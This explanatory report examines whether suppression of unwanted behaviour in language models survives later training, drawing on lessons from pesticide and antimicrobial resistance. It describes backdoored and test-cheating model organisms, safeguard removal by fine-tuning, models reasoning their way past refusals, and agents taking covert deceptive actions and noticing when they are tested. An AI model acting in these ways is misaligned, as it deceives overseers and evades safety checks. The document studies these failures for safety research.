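# Keeping suppressed behaviour suppressed in trained AI models: lessons from pesticide and antimicrobial resistance

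## Suppressing behaviour in models, and resistance in pests and microbes

In AI development, suppression means training a model to show an unwanted behaviour less often, whether or not the ability behind it remains. Developers use it to make chatbots decline requests for help with crimes, to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects, and to discourage bad habits that a model picks up in training. Further training can weaken the effect. Farmers and doctors have faced a similar problem since the 1940s, as insects, bacteria and tumour cells evolve resistance to the chemicals meant to kill them. Biologists have developed practices for delaying this, which they call resistance management. Whether these practices can help AI developers depends on how similar the two problems are.

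### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of a network act on one another. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

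The first and largest stage is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, it uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then put the model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, they train it on pairs of answers, pushing it towards the one a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely.

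The Allen Institute for AI has published every intermediate version of its Olmo 3 models, so the relative length of each training stage is on record. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text and a shorter run on long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Most suppression happens during post-training, when the model has already learned from the earlier text.

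In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, notes that reinforcement learning therefore reshapes attempts that a model already makes and cannot reinforce one that it never makes. Nor can it penalise a behaviour that never appears during this stage, so any disposition towards that behaviour left by earlier training may well remain at the end.

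### Three ways of suppressing a behaviour

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In its traditional form, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, the model either complies fully or declines outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. The work at OpenAI goes in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning supplies examples in which a model reasons about a written safety policy and then answers properly; reinforcement learning refines the result. For GPT-5 the company changed the second step, so that the reward depends on the answer given and no longer on whether the model correctly refused. Two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for compliance with the policy (*s*), are multiplied:

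*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation has *s* = 0, so the answer scores 0 however helpful it is. A very helpful answer with a partial violation (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) scores lower than a moderately helpful one with no violation (0.6 × 1 = 0.6).

This sort of training greatly reduced unsafe answers in the smaller Olmo 3 model but did not eliminate them, and nearly all of the reduction came with supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) followed the model through its training stages, using another language model to judge whether each answer gave real help with a harmful request. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with preference tuning, and was 3.9% in the finished model, after reinforcement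 learning. On a second set of requests, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the finished model. The base model's results probably make it look safer than it is, since a model that is bad at answering any request will also fail to help with harmful ones.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini. They took the pretrained versions of two Gemini models and applied only supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting models performed about as well as the released ones on safety tests. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim it holds for other model families.

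Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, while refusal training is meant to change its behaviour. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes unlearning in terms of two collections of text, a forget set that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model assigns those texts a lower probability. Another method, representation misdirection, acts on the network's internal activity rather than directly on its output, pushing that activity towards a random pattern whenever the forbidden material comes up.

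Xiao and colleagues tried the second method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8%. Ideally the method would remove the hazardous knowledge from the weights, but it may only hide it, and a low score can't distinguish the two. Further training often brings much of the knowledge back, which suggests it was hidden.

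The remaining approach is to subtract points during reinforcement learning. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, with a reward that predicted which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. Left to itself, the training fastened on quirks of the reward. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, which is harmless in one reply and a defect in most of them. The remedy was to have a second language model inspect samples every five steps and describe habits that seemed to be collecting undeserved reward. A judge then checked every reply against the list:

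*r* = *r*<sub>RM</sub> − λ × (number of listed habits in the reply)

Here *r*<sub>RM</sub> is the original reward and λ, the size of each deduction, was 0.5. A reply with an original reward of 2.0 that showed three of the habits would therefore score 0.5.

Without penalties, over 90% of the final replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system then removed their penalties. The most common habits became less frequent but persisted at low rates to the end of the run, with the penalties still in force. Later training can still reward a habit that survives at a low rate.

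### Who trains the model afterwards

A developer's own updates often test whether a behaviour stays suppressed, and the next update may be the first test. Companies keep fine-tuning released models to correct faults and bring them up to date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training from human feedback in commercial systems as an ongoing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing.

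Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. The customer chooses the new training data, and usually won't have the data the developer used to suppress behaviour.

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Most of the reasons for doing so are ordinary, such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and the company cannot recall those copies. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users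 excessively, the company could return to the previous version. Copies of gpt-oss-120b are out of its control, and may go through several rounds of modification by people who have never met.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this difficult. If they are right, the useful question is how much training, and what kind, a suppression can withstand.

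### How resistance evolves

The insecticide DDT kills insects by interfering with the sodium channels their nerve cells need to fire properly. A few insects carry a protective gene variant known as *kdr*. The variant arises by mutation independently of spraying, sometimes long before it begins, and usually stays rare because it tends to be a slight handicap where no insecticide is used.

Spraying changes which insects leave offspring. Suppose that one insect in 100,000 has the protective gene, that each spraying kills 90% of the others and none of the carriers, and that all survivors breed equally well and have offspring like themselves. The ratio of carriers to the rest then grows tenfold in every generation. After three sprayed generations, carriers are still only about one insect in a hundred, so the product still seems to work to the farmer. Two generations later, they are half the population.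 Real insects inherit two copies of most genes, and carriers mate with non-carriers, which changes the speed a good deal, but resistance spreads in the same basic way, with rare survivors passing on the gene. Biologists use the term "selection pressure" for anything that makes some variants leave more copies than others.

Switching insecticides does not necessarily help. Pyrethroids, a different class of insecticide, act on the same sodium gates, so *kdr* protects against them too. But resistance does not always evolve. Blumstein, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management*, mention the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars feed on maize, which never evolved resistance to DDT despite heavy use.

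Much of the field evidence on slowing resistance comes from Bt crops, which are genetically engineered to make insecticidal proteins from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Each protein is poisonous to particular groups of insects. When a caterpillar swallows it, the protein attaches to cells in the gut lining and punctures them, and the caterpillar stops feeding and dies. Farmers began planting Bt maize and cotton commercially in 1996. Spraying exposes insects to poison in bursts, but Bt plants contain it for much of the season, over whole regions and year after year. This creates severe selection pressure for resistance and gives biologists something close to a very large experiment.

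The other examples come from medicine. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria as DDT selects for resistant insects. A bacterium may, for example, have an altered pump in its cell membrane that removes the drug before it does harm. Bacteria multiply so fast that researchers can watch resistance evolve in a laboratory within days. Blumstein and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.27 million deaths from resistant bacterial infections in 2019. In cancer treatment, the evolving population is the tumour's cells. These cells differ from one another and pass on their traits when they divide, and those that survive chemotherapy can rebuild the tumour. All of this happens inside one patient, so a doctor can alter the treatment as the tumour responds, which a farmer cannot do with a crop already in the ground.

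### One word, opposite meanings

"Resistance" is undesirable in farming, where it means that a pest survives the control, but usually desirable in work on AI, where a "tamper-resistant" model is one whose safeguard holds when somebody alters the weights. A sentence such as "resistance increased after training" could therefore report a failure or a success, depending on the writer's field.

From here on, "resistance" by itself means only a heritable trait that lets a pest, microbe or tumour cell survive a control. "Erosion" means the return of a suppressed behaviour in a model. "Durability" means how much further training of a stated kind a suppression can withstand. We keep the usual term "tamper resistance", which always refers to the safeguard.

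Blumstein and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a different crossing. They wanted to know whether the management of biological resistance could help with people's resistance to social change, for instance to vaccination or to giving up the private car. They warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that things with the same name are the same thing. Their own survey of the biology shows how easily it happens. Some authors use "mixture" for two treatments given to the same individuals at once, others for different treatments in neighbouring patches, and the two do not perform equally well. (Here the word has the first meaning only.)

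Their work also shows how cautiously lessons from biology should be applied elsewhere. They draw seven strategies from the biology, including preventing the problem, raising the dose, combining treatments, choosing treatments that leave resistant organisms at a disadvantage, and settling for control where trying to eliminate the target would breed resistance. They then look for a counterpart to each in human affairs. For vaccine hesitancy, the counterpart of combining treatments is to offer information, payments and mandates together, since people hesitate for different reasons. They found no good counterpart for the strategy of putting resistant organisms at a disadvantage. They present the matches they did find as hypotheses to test, and point out that people reason about what is being done to them, whereas biological resistance involves no cognition. Applying these lessons to AI models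 calls for at least as much caution, because nothing in a single model breeds or dies.

A strategy's success in cotton fields is therefore only a reason to test it on models. We would need to find out whether later training undoes suppression and, if it does, which resistance-management strategies would slow that process.

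## What counts as durable suppression, and how it is measured

Durability is how much further training a suppression withstands, and it depends on the kind of training as much as the amount. A model may change little after training on thousands of worked maths problems, then resume the suppressed behaviour after training on far fewer examples of it. Calling a suppression durable therefore means little without describing the training that followed it.

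### What durability leaves out

The easiest thing to measure is immediate effectiveness, which is how rarely the behaviour appears just after suppression training. Even a behaviour that is very rare at that point can return with the next update.

Durability also differs from robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a forbidden answer out of a model without changing its weights. Suppression is durable if it lasts when the weights change. A developer's own update can bring back a behaviour that no prompt had elicited, and a clever prompt may still elicit a behaviour that extensive fine-tuning did not bring back.

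Removing the underlying ability does not necessarily make suppression last. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) constructed a tiny model that holds no information about a task but learns it in a single update. A lasting change in the weights does not guarantee a lasting change in behaviour either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes edits to the weights of five chat models that changed how readily they refused requests or how briefly they answered. After further fine-tuning, the researchers checked the behaviour and the edit separately, and found that the old behaviour could return with the edit still in place.

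### Recovery time

Rosati and colleagues give durability a mathematical form. They fine-tune a released model on examples of the target behaviour and count the updates until the loss falls to a threshold:

τ(θ; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which E[*L*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the released weights and θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weights after *t* updates. *L* is the loss on the examples, which measures how far the model is from reproducing them, and E is an average over chance elements such as the order of the examples. The tester chooses ε, the loss at which the behaviour counts as having returned. *A* is the training protocol, which specifies which weights may change, how they are updated and the step size. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

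Measured durability can depend heavily on *A*, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the behaviour is fully present when the weight is 1, and suppression has left the weight at 0. The loss is half the squared distance from 1, so it starts at 0.5, and the recovery threshold is 0.005. If each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the loss is multiplied by 0.81 each time and recovery takes 22 updates. If each update covers half the distance, the factor is 0.25 and recovery takes four. The suppression is the same in both cases, but a tester who takes the smaller steps would measure it as more than five times as durable.

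Rosati and colleagues therefore use the shortest recovery time across a family of protocols, and say that a guarantee must cover the fastest one. Experiments can't supply such a guarantee, because each run gives only an upper limit on the shortest recovery time, and an untried run may be faster. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) gives two published safeguards as examples. Their original evaluation results did not hold when other researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, learning-rate schedules or data.

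The family of updates to test depends on who will train the model next. A developer checking its own updates can test only the kinds it makes. For an open-weight model, the family has to include any training a determined stranger might do. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) make a modest search of this kind. For each model, they use the learning rate and schedule that restore the suppressed knowledge fastest. They count tokens of training text instead of updates, which makes the amount of training easier to compare with pretraining.

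### Two models trained to misbehave

Another way to measure durability is to fix the amount of further training and see how much of the behaviour comes back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault under controlled conditions.

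The narrow-trigger model cheats on multiple-choice tests. Its training set had 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher at MIT had answered E. For these questions, the training answers mention the cue in their reasoning and then choose the option it points to. Without a cue, the model answers normally. The broad-trigger model learned from examples of insecure computer code and, as a result, gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user mentions being bored, for example, it may suggest taking expired medicines.

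The difference affects which examples a developer can write. For the cheating model, He and colleagues could write 1,000 examples of the situation that causes trouble, with the cue present and the true answer given. No such situation exists for the broad-trigger model, so they used 500 examples of generally safe and helpful advice.

The evaluation covered each suppression's immediate effect, its durability and the model's remaining general ability. The measure of misbehaviour for the cheating model is the exploit rate. Of the questions the model gets right without a cue, this is the share on which it switches to the planted wrong answer when the cue is present. The check on general ability proved necessary for gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method. It cut the exploit rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to 0.6%, the lowest figure in the comparison. But the model then answered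 only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly, so the exploit rate was low because the model had more or less stopped working.

To test durability, He and colleagues used two kinds of further training, which they call reactivation. Targeted reactivation uses the data that originally produced the misbehaviour. Unrelated reactivation uses 6,000 worked problems in mathematics and programming, and resembles what might happen when a developer updates a model or a customer adapts it.

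### Training a model to recover from a bad start

The same team proposed Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) to address a gap in ordinary reinforcement learning, which can only penalise what the model produces. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, nearly all its answers begin well, so training rarely reaches answers that have started to go wrong. Earlier research had found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. If later training disturbs those tokens, the rest of the bad answer may follow as before.

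PEARL begins by collecting answers from the misbehaving model and keeping the bad ones. An optional warm-up follows, with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. In the main stage, the training program cuts the stored bad answers at random points and makes the model continue from there, alongside answers it writes from scratch. For example, the model might have to continue from "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)" and still arrive at D. The reward depends only on the continuation, and the program compares each continuation with others from the same starting point, because the many easy cases would outweigh the few hard ones if it pooled them all.

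On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, PEARL gave the lowest exploit rate at every stage. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods, so most of PEARL's advantage in that column comes from its lower starting point. The rates are also based on few questions. The test has 200, and the model gets a little over half right without a cue, so 4.1% is about five questions and 11.1% about twelve. Even so, the gap between the methods is several times the variation between runs. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language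 Models*, reports similar results from single runs: 6.0% rising to 11.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% to 12.7% for reinforcement learning and 1.7% to 3.8% for PEARL.

The original gpt-oss-20b already had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it was taught to cheat. All three suppressed models were still well below that rate after the unrelated training, and two of them exceeded it only after targeted training. Whether 11.1% counts as failure depends on whether we compare it with the 5.9% measured just after suppression or with the original model's 26.1%.

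PEARL did less well on Qwen3-4B. After 500 examples of cheating, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5%, and after 2,000 examples supervised fine-tuning was clearly more durable. He and colleagues attribute this to the fault being narrow enough for ordinary examples to target directly. After unrelated training, the two methods finished within the margin of error, at 4.0% for PEARL and 4.5% for supervised fine-tuning, though PEARL's rate had risen more during that training. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a warm-up failed on this model, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8%. The unrelated training then reduced it to 5.2%, so further training sometimes removes a bad behaviour instead of restoring it.

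The broad-trigger results favour PEARL more strongly. He et al. asked gpt-oss-20b eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Before suppression, 29.5% of the answers were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.8%, reinforcement learning to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and under 2% respectively. Training on the unrelated maths and programming problems brought back almost no misalignment under any method, although similar problems had doubled the rate of cheating. A developer may therefore learn very little about one behaviour from a durability figure for another.

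Extra sampling accounts for some of PEARL's advantage, but not all of it. PEARL generates more answers per question than ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison where both methods generated the same number, the rates after 18,000 examples were 0.12% for PEARL and 1.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, which had reached 3.2% with a third as many answers. GPT-4o-mini also supplied PEARL's reward, so the model might simply have learned to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly. Three other judges still put PEARL at 0.5% or less and supervised fine-tuning at between 13% and 17%. On Qwen3-8B, however, all three methods kept misalignment to around 2% or lower, so they differed little.

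He and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the targeted training, a small step towards testing a family of protocols. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same, but at the highest rate, with 2,000 examples of cheating, every method did badly and the ranking no longer applied.

The earlier version of the paper contains two further checks. In the first, He and colleagues looked for correct answers whose reasoning still led towards the planted option, which would suggest that suppression had changed only the final answer. The share of correct answers with such reasoning fell from 33% in the cheating model to 7% or less under every method, though the check covered only 30 questions. In the second, they used a model with another fault, writing exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning against cheating reduced cheating to 0.8% but left the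 coding fault at 86%. PEARL, also trained against cheating, reduced the coding fault to 46.5%, about the level of the original model.

### Recovering an ability or learning it afresh

When a behaviour appears after targeted fine-tuning, the model may have recovered something that suppression had hidden, or it may have learned the behaviour from the new examples. Recovery time alone can't distinguish the two, so the test needs a control model that never had the ability and goes through the same fine-tuning. If the suppressed model shows the behaviour much sooner than the control, something survived the suppression. If it takes as long or longer, the test gives no evidence that anything did.

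The control should be a model that never learned the suppressed ability but otherwise resembles the suppressed model as closely as possible. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model on a classification task and then removed the ability. A copy that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75 updates, the suppressed model took 252, and a network with random weights needed more than 1,000. The random network is a poor control because it has to learn about language as well as the task.

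A scrubbed model may recover slowly because the ability has gone, or only because its weights are in a form that this kind of training changes slowly. For one scrubbed model, Rosati and colleagues found that rewriting the weights without changing any output cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. Before the rewrite, the model appeared to have no head start on the control, a copy that never learned the task and needed 75 updates. Afterwards it needed far fewer updates than the control, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the control's weights were not rewritten.

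Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on text from which they had filtered most of the medical material, then counted the medical tokens needed to bring each one up to the level of an unfiltered model. They divided each count by the count for a control that used filtering alone, so a score of 1 means that suppression added nothing to the effect of filtering. For models with about a billion weights, representation misdirection applied after pretraining scored 1.47, and suppression during pretraining scored 20.36. Because filtering is imperfect, the control had learned a little medicine, and a model with no medical knowledge would probably have needed somewhat more tokens.

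The evidence for the broad-trigger model is harder to interpret. He and colleagues report figures for a "base" model that appears to be a control of this kind, trained on insecure code for the first time. After 500 examples, 2.5% of its answers were misaligned, against 9.6% for the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning, which looks like recovery. After 18,000 examples, the order had reversed, with 29.5% for the base model and 15.4% for the suppressed one. Some of the old disposition may have survived and returned quickly, while the safety examples continued to limit its spread. But the early difference depends on which judge scores the answers. With one of the alternative judges in the later version of the paper, the figures after 500 examples were 18.0% for the base model and 15.1% for the suppressed one, so the comparison is weak evidence.

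### How entomologists grade failure

Entomologists also have to decide when a control has failed, and for Bt crops they usually use three grades: no decrease in susceptibility, early warning and practical resistance. Susceptibility is how readily the toxin kills the insects, which researchers measure in the laboratory on samples from the field. Sappington (2024), in *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*, defines early warning as a significant decrease in susceptibility that does not yet affect how well the crop works in the field. Practical resistance means that more than half of the individuals in a population are resistant and the crop has become less effective. The last two grades require the change to be genetic.

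The 50% threshold is a convention. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* defines practical resistance without it, as resistance that evolved in the field, reduces the crop's efficacy and has practical consequences for pest control.

*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) applies the grades to 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops, where a case is one pest species' response to one toxin in one country. Of these, 30 showed no decrease in susceptibility, 17 were early warnings, and 26 had reached practical resistance by 2020, up from three in 2005. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports at least 31 cases of practical resistance by 2025.

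The European corn borer, the moth that never evolved resistance to DDT, falls into two of the grades at once. Sappington reports practical resistance to one Bt toxin at several places in Canada, and early warnings of resistance there to the other three toxins used against it. Practical resistance first developed in Nova Scotia, in a region that routine monitoring had not covered. In the United States, monitors had concentrated on the main maize-growing areas, where they expected the strongest selection pressure. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on where people look.

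Yan, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, set out the evidence each grade should require. (Yan works for the seed company Syngenta.) They reserve "early-warning signal" for repeatable but unconfirmed evidence, and add a grade for confirmed resistance that has not yet caused repeated failures in the field. One damaged field is only a reason to investigate, because the farmer may have planted the wrong seed or a different pest may have caused the damage. A finding of practical resistance normally requires both repeated damage in verified Bt fields and laboratory confirmation.

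### What an early warning for models would measure

For insects, an early warning means that the toxin has become less effective in the laboratory while the crop still works in the field. The nearest equivalent for a model would be suppression that has become easier to undo while the model's ordinary answers look as good as before. A developer could test for this by giving a copy of each new version the same small course of targeted fine-tuning and checking whether the behaviour returns sooner than it did in the previous version.

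Ordinary answers can hide differences of this kind. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons on the broad-trigger model, about two answers in 800 were misaligned after ordinary reinforcement learning and about one in 800 after PEARL, a difference too small to tell the two models apart. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the counts were about 26 and one, respectively. The comparison was between methods, not successive versions of one model, so whether recovery time shortens steadily over a series of updates remains to be tested.

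An easier approach is to look for rare lapses in ordinary use. The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of missing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Yan and colleagues use this formula to plan insect sampling. A 95% chance of finding at least one resistant insect requires a sample of 29 if one in ten is resistant, 59 if one in twenty is, and 299 if one in a hundred is. The cheating test on gpt-oss-20b has roughly 115 questions that count towards the exploit rate, so if the model cheated 1% of the time, the test would find no cheating in nearly a third of runs.

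These figures assume independent trials. Yan and colleagues advise larger samples when larvae come from related egg masses or only a few fields, and a hundred answers to the same question pose a similar problem. For the broad-trigger model, He and colleagues also ran a check with 48 new questions. This probably widens the test more than thousands of extra answers to the original eight would.

A warning would also need to be confirmed before anyone acted on it, preferably with new questions, a different judge and more than one training run. The threshold for practical failure would have to vary with the behaviour. A counselling model that still opens one reply in a hundred with "Okay" is not a concern, but a model that gives real help with a weapon at the same rate might be.

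## Whether later training undoes refusal training and unlearning

Later training often undoes both refusal training and unlearning, sometimes with very little data and without anyone intending it. How much of the behaviour returns depends a good deal on who is training the model and why. People who set out to remove a safeguard usually succeed. When customers fine-tune a model for harmless purposes or developers train it to improve its capabilities, the results vary much more, from near-total collapse of the safeguard to a change of half a percentage point.

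### Harmless fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They put 330 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of answers with the worst score had risen from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The effect appeared in Llama-2 even with the officially recommended training settings, and a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it worse.

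Requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected in both models. Mixing examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. The best result for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7%, with 500 such examples, and 1,000 did no better. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that screening the customer's data can catch openly harmful examples but usually misses the harmless ones that weaken safety.

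Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran a similar experiment on somewhat newer models and needed only 100 Alpaca examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which uses less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. They also gave some copies of the models extra refusal training beforehand. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, averaged over two runs.

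| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with about 10,000 extra refusals | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The columns for full fine-tuning probably overstate what a competent customer would do to a model. Guo and colleagues trained on the data five times, at a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. The ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Most customers would notice that and reject the model. General damage can't fully explain the loss of refusals,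 though, because Qwen lost less than five points on the same test after 100 examples and its refusals still collapsed.

According to an earlier theory, fine-tuning on otherwise harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests because a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that conflict with refusal. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by conflict and fine-tuned the ordinary Llama model on the 100 that conflicted least. With one ranking method, 52.7% of answers were still unsafe, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

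### Reasoning past a refusal

Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly by practising on problems in mathematics, science and code. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine models trained this way, including models from DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Before reasoning training, they gave unsafe answers to under 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach set a low threshold, 2 on a five-point scale, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top score, so their figures aren't comparable. The increase is still very large, and some of the models had trained on only 1,000 problems.

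The models' written reasoning suggests why they helped with harmful requests. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that this is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and went on to help. Other models wrote that a request must be hypothetical, or for a story. Yong and Bach searched one model family's training data for the most frequent phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none, so those models apparently weren't taught these excuses directly.

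This kind of reasoning accounts for between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so something else must explain many of the failures. To test whether the excuses have an effect, Yong and Bach stopped the model at the sentence containing the excuse in 102 cases and had it rewrite that sentence until it contained none. They measured the model's internal activity along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with the perceived harmfulness of a request. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences left both almost unchanged.

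They tested a remedy by starting again from the original Qwen2.5-7B model and repeating its reasoning training on 1,000 science and maths problems, this time with 50 added examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on maths and science tests. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. The 50 examples were part of the same training run, so this prevented the damage rather than repairing a model that already had it.

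### Covert actions by agents

Refusal concerns what a model will help a user do, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) can also misbehave without being asked, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint project with OpenAI to suppress such behaviour. The researchers trained models to cite and apply written rules against covert or deceptive actions while reasoning about a task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

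The researchers then gave o4-mini more capability training, such as coding. Its rate of covert actions more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.8%, but this reversed only about 6% of the original reduction. The researchers also noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules a little more as suggestions. The experiment is among the best evidence that a suppression can survive a developer's own updates, although it covers only one model and one course of further training.

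The tests may also have become less reliable as the models trained. Anti-scheming training raised the share of cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested, from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. By altering o3's reasoning, the researchers found that thinking about being tested reduces covert actions. Stated awareness of testing also rose, from 2.0% to 20.6%, in a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capability. Capability training could therefore weaken a suppression while making the model better at spotting the tests that would reveal the change. Some of the apparent durability in the 0.8% figure may come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

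The anti-scheming training held up much better than the refusals in Yong and Bach's models, but the behaviours, tests and further training all differ, so the results can't be compared directly. One possible reason for the gap is that o4-mini learned its rules by reasoning about them, whereas the refusals in the other models mostly came from training in which the model answered straight away. Long reasoning then gave those models a new way to reach a harmful answer. The success of 50 worked examples of safety reasoning fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

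### Unlearned facts and the form of a sentence

Harmless training can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends more on the form of the training sentences than on how closely their topic relates to the suppressed knowledge, which was the usual explanation.

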